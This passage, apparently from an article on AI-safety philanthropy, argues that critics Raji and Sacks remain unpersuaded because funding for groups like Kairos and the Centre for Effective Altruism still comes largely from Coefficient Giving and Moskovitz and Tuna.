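It did much less to change critics' minds. Raji and Sacks disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but both objected to where the money came from, and the source has changed little. Coefficient Giving still funds both Kairos and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The $200 million that other donors supplied in 2025 was for all of Coefficient Giving's causes, including lead poisoning, so it is not evidence that AI safety has become less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.
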